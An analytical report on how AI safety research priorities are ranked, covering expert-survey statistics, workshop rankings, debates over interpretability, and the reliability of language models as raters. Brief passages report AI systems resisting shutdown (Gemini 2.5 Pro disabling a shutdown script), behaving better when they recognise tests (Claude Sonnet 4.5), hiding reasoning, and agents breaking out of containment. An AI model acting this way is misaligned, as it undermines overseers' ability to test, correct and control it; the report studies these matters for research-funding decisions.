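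The other 29 areas received two or fewer ratings on at least one scale, so O'Brien and colleagues left them out of the ranking. They include every area in the categories of fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, along with tests of whether AI can automate AI research, an ability that could speed up the development of dangerous systems. Their absence doesn't mean specialists had a low opinion of them.

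### The cut-off of 4.0

O'Brien and colleagues' list of the 15 most promising areas contains those with the highest promise scores, although the paper describes them as the areas that averaged at least 4.0 on both scales. Exactly 15 areas met that cut-off, but they are not the same 15. Safety in multi-agent interactions, ranked 11th on the list, averaged 3.86 for tractability, and research on how language models reason, ranked 12th, averaged 3.50. The paper also includes the latter in a separate table of areas that are important but hard to make progress on.

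The two areas that should have replaced them ranked 16th and 19th. One covers transparency and communication protocols, and the other is pluralistic value alignment, which tries to make AI systems reflect the values of many different people.

Correcting the list wouldn't make it much more reliable. Six of the 15 areas that meet the cut-off, including methods for controlling untrusted models, have an average rating of exactly 4.0 on at least one scale. A single lower vote would remove any of these six from the list.

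### What the variances show

Answers spread evenly over the five points would have a variance of 2, so a higher variance means that answers clustered at the two ends. Importance ratings for "Feature and circuit analysis", which looks for the parts of a neural network that perform particular functions, had a variance of 2.95. The variance was 2.63 for "Building verifiable and robust AI architectures", which aims at systems simple enough to prove safe, and 0.50 for monitoring AI agents.

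With so few raters, one can almost reconstruct the individual answers from the published figures. For circuit analysis, only two sets of seven whole-number ratings fit the average and the variance: 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1. Neither set includes a neutral rating of 3. For verifiable architectures, either seven or eight of the 12 raters gave a 5, and three or four gave a 1 or a 2. Most raters did not hold the mild approval that the average of 3.92 suggests. A fund might support this area if it follows its most enthusiastic advisers, but might not if it averages their scores.

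Areas with an average near the top of the scale have less room to vary. If an area averages 5, everyone must have given it a 5 and the variance must be zero. For an average of m, the variance is largest when every answer is a 1 or a 5:

largest possible variance = (m − 1)(5 − m) × n / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of raters, and the last factor is there because the published variances divide by n − 1. Dividing the actual variance by this maximum gives a fairer comparison:

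| Research area | Average importance | Variance | Largest possible | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 | 0.44 | 2.90 | 15% |
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 4.38 | 0.38 | 2.25 | 17% |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 0.50 | 1.38 | 36% |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 2.95 | 4.45 | 66% |
| Verifiable and robust architectures | 3.92 | 2.63 | 3.45 | 76% |

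Measured by raw variance, raters disagreed about six times as much over circuit analysis as over monitoring agents, but the ratio falls below two after adjusting for the upper limit of the rating scale. Ratings near that limit have little room to vary, which also helps explain why all five areas that the paper lists as having the strongest consensus were among its 15 most promising.

Chance may also explain some of the extreme values. Seven people answering at random would typically produce a variance within about 0.8 of 2, so 2.95 is high but not extraordinary, and circuit analysis is in the table because it was one of the most disputed of 76 areas. The contrast within interpretability is more convincing because the same small group of specialists probably rated most of its areas. The variance for importance was 2.55 for the foundations of interpretability and 0.55 for checking whether interpretability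 methods work.

### Raters who choose what they rate

O'Brien and colleagues invited researchers who had published in an area and asked them to rate the fields they knew best. The resulting opinions were informed but probably also favourable, because people seldom spend years on research they consider useless. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check for bias towards respondents' own work because the survey was anonymous. They report that 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area a 4 or more on both scales, and they regard this as a strong signal for funders. However, this result is not very surprising, since the specialists each rated about ten areas in their own fields.

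However, three people who chose the category on understanding deep learning gave two of its areas an average importance of only 2.00. Specialists therefore don't always rate areas in their own field highly, and the bias may be stronger in some fields than in others.

Fields are hard to compare when bias differs between their raters. Weapons tests scored 20.22 and circuit analysis 10.86, but different people produced those numbers, so the gap alone isn't enough reason for a fund to choose a capability evaluation over interpretability. Three of the top five areas are tests of specific capabilities, and all three seem to belong to one category, which had only three or four raters. If those few people tended to give high scores, or were unusually worried about near-term misuse, that alone could have put the three areas near the top.

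The 2014 NeurIPS model could separate a paper's quality from a reviewer's harshness because reviewers' assignments overlapped. In this survey, many respondents rated only one or two categories, and the published tables don't show who rated what. An intraclass correlation calculated from the area averages would count generous scoring by one group of respondents as a real difference between areas, making the survey look more reliable than it was.

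A crossed design, in which every rater scores every area, would solve most of this problem, but it would have required 5,565 assessments instead of 546. The invitation estimated about ten minutes per category, so each respondent would have needed more than three hours. A shorter version would ask everyone to rate the same ten or so areas from different fields in addition to their own. Comparing scores on the shared areas would show which raters are generous in general.

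They would not reveal someone who is strict about most research but favors their own. To detect that, a survey would also need to compare specialists' ratings of their own field with outsiders' ratings of it. If outsiders gave circuit analysis a 2 and its specialists gave it a 4, the specialists could be biased or the outsiders could have missed something. A fund would at least know which areas to examine more closely.

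### The 2026 AI security priorities

A later exercise came much closer to a crossed design. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop held by the AI security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND. The 14 participants independently rated the importance of projects on a shared list from 1 to 5 before discussing their reasons. The final list had 68 projects.

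The organisers then converted the five ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions in the scoring guide, and averaged the results. A 5 therefore counts ten times as much as a 4, so the ranking depends mostly on the share of raters who gave a 5.

A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first, with an average of 46.89 on the converted scale. That average is possible only if nine of the 14 participants rated it, giving four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2, which average 4.00 on the original scale. Confidential computing, which protects a model's data and weights in secure hardware while it runs, averaged 4.36 on the original scale but ranked fourth after conversion. If one person had given the deterrence strategy a 4 instead of a 5, it would have fallen from first place to seventh. Gekker and colleagues warn that the conversion may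 amplify extreme ratings.

They also ranked projects by cost-effectiveness:

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and researchers counted the groups already working on it. The formula divides credit equally among everyone working on a project, so a project that two groups already work on gets a third of the score it would have if nobody did. This changed the order almost completely. An online hub of security resources came first, with 2.29, although its importance was only 8.75. The deterrence strategy scored 0.18. Before the organisers merged similar projects, only one project, protocols for auditing the security of AI companies and systems, was in the top ten by both measures.

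Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the most cost-effective priorities as foundational, such as shared resources and incident response, while the most important ones tend to need governments, large partnerships or deep technical research. A ranking of research priorities can therefore depend as much on whether experts are asked about importance or cost-effectiveness as on which experts are asked.

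The workshop participants seem to have disagreed less about their most disputed projects than the survey's respondents did about their most disputed areas. The highest standard deviation for any project was 1.34 on the original scale, which is a variance of 1.80, compared with 2.95 in the survey. Participants might have found concrete projects easier to judge than broad research areas. They had also read the same background material, and the organisers had recruited them largely through professional networks. The published tables cover only 20 of the 68 projects and give no individual scores, so outsiders can't calculate the reliability of the ratings.

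### Where the rankings overlap

The two lists cover somewhat different ground. The 2026 workshop included government policy, which the 2025 survey excluded, and asked about importance for AI security, not about reducing severe harm. Neither asked about existential risk. Several technical topics appear in both, though the descriptions don't match exactly:

| Topic | 2025 survey: importance, tractability, rank of 76 | 2026 workshop: importance rank, cost-effectiveness |
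|---|---|---|
| Monitoring agents, or limiting what they may do | 4.67, 4.22, 4th | 3rd, 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 4.57, 3.43, 23rd | 4th, 0.02 |
| Secure storage of model weights | 4.50, 3.25, 31st | 9th, 0.03 |
| Formal verification | 3.82, 3.09, 54th | 10th, 0.03 |

The two groups agreed most on confidential computing and protecting weights, which both considered important but difficult. Comparing only the survey's promise ranking with the workshop's importance ranking would hide this agreement, because promise already includes tractability. The groups differed more on formal verification, but the survey asked about proving that AI systems meet safety requirements in general, while the workshop considered proofs that an AI cannot take particular actions, such as copying itself out of a company's computers.

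This agreement is not independent confirmation. The survey's organisers cited examples of work in each area and invited each example's first author. They cited work by Sella Nevo, a senior author of the 2026 paper, in three areas concerning the protection of model weights and data centres, so they presumably invited him. O'Brien and colleagues also thank Buck Shlegeris, another author of that paper, for his feedback on the survey.

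Financial interests could also affect a ranking. Irregular sells security assessments and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. For cost-effectiveness, audit protocols ranked second and specifications for red-teaming ranked third. Gekker and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. Workshop participants rather than the company rated importance, but Irregular's researchers helped design the method.

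*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors and reports a high level of agreement. Its priorities include tests of cyberattack and biological weapons capabilities, ways to test models that know they are being tested, and real-time monitoring of agents, all of which resemble areas near the top of the 2025 survey. But the list also includes data filtering, open-weight models, incident response and much else, so it was bound to overlap with the survey. Because it has no scores or ranks, contributors could all endorse it while disagreeing completely about which item should get the next $10 million.

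Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, reports a larger study in which 272 experts prioritised 24 kinds of risk. For 18 of these risks, the experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10% if developers and governments carried on as usual. The experts ranked risks rather than research areas, and there may be little useful research to do on a serious risk. The study also set its threshold for catastrophe at more than a million deaths, 10,000 times the survey's threshold.

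## Why specialists disagree about interpretability research

The survey by O'Brien and colleagues found specialists sharply divided over circuit analysis, a central part of interpretability, but their ratings don't explain why. Interpretability researchers and their critics have argued in public for years, so we can infer from their arguments which beliefs could explain the division.

Dario Amodei (2025), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, considers interpretability research essential and finds it unacceptable, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, for humanity to deploy very powerful AI systems without knowing how they work. Charbel-Raphaël (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, doubts that the research will catch a deceptive model and worries that it will help developers build more powerful models. At Google DeepMind, Nanda, Engels and colleagues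 (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, say they are disappointed by attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks and want interpretability researchers to work on specific safety problems instead. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the original goal of fully understanding networks.

Specialists disagree partly about facts that experiments could settle, such as what interpretability methods can detect. They also disagree about how much time remains, what would count as success and which dangers matter most.

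### What the method can do

Amodei argues that watching a model's behaviour in ordinary tests can't rule out deception, because a deceptive one may behave well whenever it detects signs of a test. He wants the equivalent of a brain scan for models, which would reveal a tendency to lie or seek power.

The main obstacle has been that most single neurons in language models seemed to respond to a mix of unrelated concepts. Many researchers explained this as superposition, a way for a network to store more concepts than it has neurons. They trained a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mix into cleaner "features". Anthropic found over 30 million features in one of its models this way, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case 30 million is at most 3%. He also describes an exercise in which one team hid a flaw in a model and several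 other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. The tools were evidently useful, but the exercise doesn't show they were necessary.

Charbel-Raphaël objects that a list of features wouldn't reveal whether a model is dangerous. A feature that responds to guns may only mean that the model can recognise a gun. There may also be no deceptive plan to find, because a model might start planning only when it saw a chance to seize power. He cites a scale by the researcher Evan Hubinger with eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help against deception. In 2023 he judged that the field had reached level two. Some critics go further and argue that nobody could ever tell well-hidden deception from harmless randomness. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* replies that even if such hiding is possible in principle, ordinary training may not produce it.

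One later case supports Amodei. Nanda and colleagues report that when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this awareness, and misbehaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. Testing behaviour alone had given a false result, which access to the model's internals partly corrected. But the team was looking for one particular kind of awareness, and might not have noticed a form of deception that nobody had thought of.

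The main alternative to interpretability, monitoring the reasoning that models write out, has become less dependable. Charbel-Raphaël preferred this approach in 2023. He put about 60% on a set of hypotheses under which models near human level would have to do much of their planning in readable language, while Fabien Roger, who had proposed the hypotheses, gave them 20%. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes interpretability more valuable even if its own methods have not improved, because a fund should compare it with the alternatives.

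In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the belief that neurons mix unrelated jobs. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, though it used weaker tools and an older model.

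Other specialists were less impressed. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch, and Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

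Cammarata's 97% and Hilton's 0.01% probably measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose function he can name. Someone could name the function of every neuron and still not know how they work together to produce a plan, just as someone could know every employee's job title without knowing the company's strategy. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

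### The time available

Amodei said in 2025 that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts were right, reliable diagnosis would arrive three to nine years after such AI. Amodei replies that partial progress also helps, and that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use for interpretability, though even the whole lead would not close the gap. Anthropic's official goal, that interpretability would reliably detect most model problems by 2027, was more ambitious than his bet.

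Sceptics point to the field's record. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* notes that this research has gone on for over a decade. Nanda, one of the field's founders, no longer sees a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him.

The highest-rated comment on Charbel-Raphaël's post calls this the wrong way to think about new science, because breakthroughs open up possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand. A comment on the DeepMind post similarly argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues concede this might be true and think some researchers should keep following their curiosity. But they expect too many to do so anyway, because such work is more enjoyable, and recommend that the next researcher choose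 something practical.

By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved in the same direction. Lindsey writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding neural networks, but now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers need to know why their models have misbehaved, for example in cyberattacks on real systems.

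The two teams did not reach these conclusions independently. The DeepMind post uses the Lindsey team's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its main example, and Lindsey commented on a draft.

### What counts as success

Nanda and colleagues judge a method by whether it helps with a proxy task, a problem that researchers can test on today's models and that resembles one they expect to face with more dangerous models. They adopted this standard after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. They had got autoencoders to reproduce a network's activity more closely, but couldn't tell whether this helped with safety. When they tried practical tasks, the results were mostly poor. For example, they had expected classifiers built from autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better, but the classifiers generally did not. The team gave the research lower priority, though it still considers autoencoders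 useful for discovering things that nobody has thought to look for. This judgment deserves some weight because the team was criticising its own work.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability loses what made it worthwhile if researchers must beat simpler methods that ignore a model's internals. The work that survives would then be whatever improves a measurement, whether or not anyone understands the model better. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes the opposite view, that engineering progresses through concrete results and understanding is overrated. Experiments can't easily settle this dispute, because the two sides would read the same result differently.

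DeepMind researchers investigated why the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. They read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. After they told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. Nanda and colleagues count this as a success for their approach of trying the simplest method first. But they never examined the model's internals, so a sceptic could cite the same investigation as evidence that interpretability is unnecessary.

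Some researchers acknowledge that their approach is broader than interpretability in the traditional sense. If a fund asks its advisers to rate "interpretability", one might rate attempts to reverse-engineer a network and another might rate this broader kind of work. Their scores could be far apart even if they would agree about every individual project.

Advisers' ratings may also differ because some are rating the whole field and others are rating the value of adding another researcher. Charbel-Raphaël thinks some people should work on interpretability, but fewer than do now. At the end of one training programme in 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were about interpretability. Someone who thinks the first hundred researchers were valuable but the next hundred would be wasted could honestly give a 9 if rating the whole field, or a 2 if rating the value of adding another researcher.

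### Possible harm

Charbel-Raphaël argues that interpretability speeds up AI development. He says that research on induction heads, which help language models continue repeated patterns, led to better model designs. A technique for reading a model's intermediate predictions closely resembles one that makes models run faster. He expects such knowledge to be easier to use for capabilities than for safety, because developers have clear measures of capability but not of safety. He also fears that partial understanding would give developers false confidence.

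Amodei's plans give the first worry some support, since he wants Anthropic to use interpretability commercially and gain an advantage in industries that need explanations for decisions. That doesn't mean the research would make AI more dangerous, and the revenue could pay for more safety work. Charbel-Raphaël gives examples of harm without estimating its size, so a reviewer has to guess whether the harm outweighs the benefits.

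### How beliefs about danger change a ranking

Even reviewers who agreed on everything so far could rank research agendas differently because they fear different catastrophes. A simple formula shows when this happens:

value of an agenda = sum over all threats of (probability of the threat × share of that probability the agenda removes)

If there is only one threat, its probability doesn't affect how research projects rank. Suppose interpretability would remove 2% of the risk that a deceptive AI takes over, and a capability evaluation would remove 0.5%. Interpretability is then four times as valuable whether the chance of a takeover is 90% or 0.1%, because that chance multiplies the value of both.

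It no longer cancels when there is a second threat, such as a catastrophic pandemic that someone engineers with AI's help. Suppose two raters agree on how much each agenda would reduce each threat, and both put the chance of such a pandemic at 2%. Rater 1 puts the chance of a takeover at 20%, and Rater 2 puts it at 0.2%. The last two columns give the reduction in total risk, in percentage points.

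| Agenda | Takeover risk removed | Pandemic risk removed | Value to Rater 1 | Value to Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 2% | 0.2% | 0.404 | 0.008 |
| Capability evaluation | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.130 | 0.031 |

Rater 1 values interpretability at 20 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.002 = 0.404 points, about three times as much as the evaluation. Rater 2 values the evaluation about four times as much as interpretability. They would fund different projects even though they agree on each project's effects.

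The ranking depends on how likely the threats are relative to each other, not on the total risk. With these reductions, interpretability comes first whenever a takeover is more than about 0.87 times as likely as a pandemic. Two people who both put the total risk at 10% will disagree if one attributes nearly all of it to a takeover and the other to a pandemic. People whose totals differ by a factor of a hundred will agree on the ranking if they divide the risk in the same proportions. The total does affect the size of the estimates. Rater 1 values interpretability 50 times as highly as Rater 2 does, so a fund that compared only their estimates would wrongly think they disagreed about the research.

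If interpretability research has harmful side effects, raters who would otherwise disagree only about how much it helps may disagree about whether it helps at all. Suppose it speeds up AI enough to increase the pandemic risk by 1% of its current level, instead of reducing it by 0.2%. Rater 1 would still value it at 0.38 points, but Rater 2 would value it at −0.016 points and should oppose it even if it were free.

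The formula also shows why people who fear AI aren't necessarily enthusiastic about interpretability. Charbel-Raphaël is worried enough to want powerful AI delayed by decades, but he thinks interpretability would remove very little of the risk. In practice, beliefs about the size of the risk and about how much interpretability would reduce it may be connected, because someone who expects AI systems to be cunning may also expect them to defeat interpretability tools.

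Adding up threats in this way becomes inaccurate when total risk is very high. For someone who thinks a takeover is 99% likely, preventing a pandemic achieves little, because the takeover would almost certainly happen anyway.

### How far apart the beliefs are

Public estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, often called P(doom), cover almost the whole possible range. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists 0% from Yann LeCun, about 50% from Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, and nearly 100% from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. These people are well known partly for their strong opinions, so the list probably exaggerates how much typical researchers disagree. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for producing such figures. People also differ on whether "doom" includes the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss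 of human control.

A single total is also of little use for ranking agendas, which requires a probability for each threat. Researchers have not yet agreed on a list of threats. *Solving the Right Problem*, by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, reviews existing accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, with the eventual aim of helping researchers agree, but the reviewers are still collecting and screening documents. Until they finish, one adviser may leave out a threat that another considers the most important, which affects the ranking in the same way as giving that threat a probability of zero.

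Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with AI experience, mostly academics, and found that their answers formed two clusters. One group tended to see AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while the other expected advanced AI to develop drives of its own. Agreement on general statements hid much of this division. Most respondents (77%) thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements.

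Safety researchers were much less likely than academics to say that people overstate the risks, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale compared with 3.27. But all the averages for safety researchers are consistent with whole-number answers from just seven people, most of whom had probably taken part in the fellowship that funded the survey. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed responded, so the survey is better evidence that the two outlooks exist than of how common they are.

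Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from rejecting its arguments. People who knew the term "instrumental convergence", the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation, were less likely to think the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, so their worry may have led to their familiarity.

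### Whether argument narrows the gap

Field also gave participants a short passage to read, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. The warnings had no clear effect. This is only weak evidence that arguments don't persuade people, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people, divided among the four passages, reached the final part of the survey.

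In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute gave people who disagreed about AI risk a much better chance to persuade each other. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, and the other two were specialists. The concerned participants were all specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for possible events before 2030 that would change their minds.

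| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100, before the project | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, after the project | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has displaced humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap shrank by about five points, but argument was not the only cause. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. The remaining gap doesn't seem to come from misunderstanding, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

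One of the best questions they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 points to 21.5, about 5%. Even the answer to a good question leaves a sceptic's estimate far from the other side's. In the Institute's illustration, a sceptic who starts with an estimate of 1% and thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening would raise the estimate to 3.4% if it did and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't.

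The groups also differed on which questions mattered most. Concerned participants mainly wanted to know how alignment research would go, while sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour. The same result could therefore be important evidence to one adviser and nearly irrelevant to another. A capability evaluation may also have some value as evidence, apart from helping to prevent a catastrophe. In 2026, AI agents from leading companies broke out of containment. This is closer to what the sceptics asked for than any theoretical argument, but nobody seems to have published new forecasts from the same participants.

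The groups agreed much more about the distant future than about this century. Both expected powerful AI by 2100, and they gave similar chances of severe harm (extinction or a large fall in population or well-being) over 1,000 years. Much of their disagreement was about how quickly things would go wrong. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while concerned participants thought of the species that died out after humans arrived. This difference could affect how they rate interpretability. Although someone who expects humans to remain in charge until 2450 has less reason to fear a takeover soon, they have more reason to fund the slow work of understanding networks completely.

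Participants in both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds by 2030. The Institute thinks this is mainly because a change of mind among people they trust would suggest surprising new evidence, though it can't rule out that participants would simply be deferring to their peers.

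## Language models as raters

A language model can evaluate research much faster than a fund's advisers can. The Unjournal paid about $1 per evaluation when it had GPT-5 Pro evaluate papers, according to *Appendix A*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders had about nine minutes for each application in 2026. A fund could therefore use models to replace its advisers or to add to their ratings. The added ratings are most useful if the models make different mistakes from one another and from the advisers.

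### Consistent committees

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRES*, imitated the NeurIPS experiments with models in place of people. A model first reviewed each paper against a list of more than 60 questions. It then read up to 20,000 random pairs of papers, along with their reviews, and chose the better paper in each pair. The researchers used these choices to calculate a chess-style rating for each paper and counted the top quarter as accepted. They did this with two OpenAI models and two Google models and compared the resulting lists of accepted papers.

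Many pairs of models disagreed on fewer papers than the human committees did at NeurIPS (25.9% in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021). Disagreement was lowest between models from the same company. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models can be significantly more consistent than human reviewers. However, some pairs from different companies disagreed on more than 37.5% of papers, the rate expected if each model had selected a quarter of the papers at random. A fund that used only one company's models might get very stable decisions that another company's models would reverse.

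The comparison with people also favours the models. All four models used the same method and the same kind of detailed question list, while human reviewers decide for themselves what matters most. The 20,000 comparisons covered about 2,700 test papers, or about 15 comparisons per paper, while human committees had three or four reviewers per paper. If one human review has a reliability of 0.3, the average of four has a reliability of 0.63 and the average of 15 has 0.87. Running the same model twice measured something closer to one reviewer's consistency over time than to agreement between reviewers.

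There is also little evidence that the ratings were valid. The researchers looked for questions whose answers predicted how many influential citations a paper would get within a year. Their best predictions were off by 1.92 citations on average. Predicting zero for every paper would have been off by about 2.07, the average number of influential citations in the dataset, if the test papers were typical.

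A single model may also give inconsistent answers. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tests models on choices between two options in research and engineering, reports that many change their answer when the options swap places. It therefore asks each question in both orders and counts an answer as correct only if it is right both times. A fund could also ask in both orders and treat a reversal as a sign that the model does not reliably favor either option.

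### Shared mistakes

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text and then go through similar training. If most online articles about interpretability are enthusiastic, three models might all give an interpretability proposal a 9 because they learned from those articles. Agreement among three people who had read different things and never spoken to each other would be better evidence.

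A standard formula estimates how much independent evidence a panel provides. If k raters' errors have an average correlation of c, then

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence in a pair followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, effective votes. Adding more similar models could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

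All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous answer would almost never have been wrong. By the same formula, human annotators provided between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. But an answer counted as right if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it, so some of the models' shared errors may have been reasonable minority readings.

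More capable models may need even more caution. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers to a prompt. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. Using models from several companies didn't help much, because the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's models.

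Hossain and colleagues could not identify why the models make similar errors. Training smaller models further on people's preferences did not make their errors more alike, so such training is probably not the whole explanation. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three models from different companies did better by themselves, at 93.3%. Independence between raters is therefore useful, but not if the added raters are too inaccurate.

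Both studies needed correct answers to calculate these correlations. A fund that asks three models how much a project would reduce existential risk has no correct answers to check them against, so it can see when the models agree but can't tell how much of that agreement comes from shared mistakes.

### Agreement with scientists

Funds can at least check whether models agree with experts. The largest such test is *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of the study that found AI rarely proposes that something has no effect. The researchers took 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science and had 26 models propose hypotheses about each paper's central question. They then invited the papers' authors to rate the proposals, and 6,749 scientists provided 25,139 sets of ratings for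 novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue the idea.

Every model predicted no effect less often than the scientists had in their own papers. Bao and colleagues suggest that this is because scientists seldom publish negative results, so the models' training data contains few of them. The finding is about generating ideas, so it doesn't show that a model would approve too many grants. Still, a model trained on few accounts of failed research may have trouble recognising a project that will achieve nothing.

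The researchers also had three models rate the hypotheses. The models' scores clustered a little above the middle of the nine-point scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores barely reduced the clustering. No model's scores correlated with the scientists' scores above 0.35 on any question, which Bao and colleagues consider weak agreement.

But a second scientist might have done no better than the models. In the study's human benchmark, conference reviewers agreed about which of two papers was better 61% of the time. If scores follow a bell curve, two raters whose scores correlate at r agree on a pair with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. So 61% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34, almost exactly the best the models achieved.

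The models did much worse at choosing between two hypotheses about the same paper. The one with a search tool matched the scientist's preference 41% of the time for feasibility, 55% for probability and 43% for novelty, where guessing would give 50%. It probably fell below 50% on feasibility and novelty because it often gave both hypotheses nearly the same score. These models were from 2025, and newer ones may be better, but a fund choosing among similar proposals should test them on such choices before relying on them.

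Training can improve a model's agreement with experts. Bao and colleagues trained a small model on the scientists' ratings, and its versions for biology and social science matched the scientists' preferences in 62–69% of new pairs, depending on the field and the question. That is above the human benchmark, but the benchmark comes from conference reviewers judging whole papers, a different task. The training could also have taught the model the scientists' biases, such as their preference for ideas that resembled their own. If a safety fund trained a model on its managers' past scores, the model might predict their next scores well and repeat their mistakes.

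### The Unjournal's comparison

Klotzbücher and colleagues compared GPT-5 Pro's ratings of 45 papers with those of The Unjournal's paid evaluators. The model read each paper once and followed the same guidelines as the evaluators. Its overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the evaluators' averages. Averages contain less error than single ratings, which tends to raise the correlation. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated a correlation of 0.44 between the model and one evaluator, compared with 0.43 between two evaluators.

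The table extends the same correction to other questions.

| Question | Two human evaluators | GPT-5 Pro and one evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Advancing knowledge and practice | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Relevance to global priorities | 0.13 | 0.33 |

On relevance, GPT-5 Pro agreed with an evaluator more than twice as closely as a second evaluator did, but the correlation between evaluators, 0.13 across about 37 papers, is probably too low by chance. If it really were 0.13, even a rater who knew exactly what evaluators think on average could correlate with one of them at no more than √0.13, or 0.36, and GPT-5 Pro came close to that limit.

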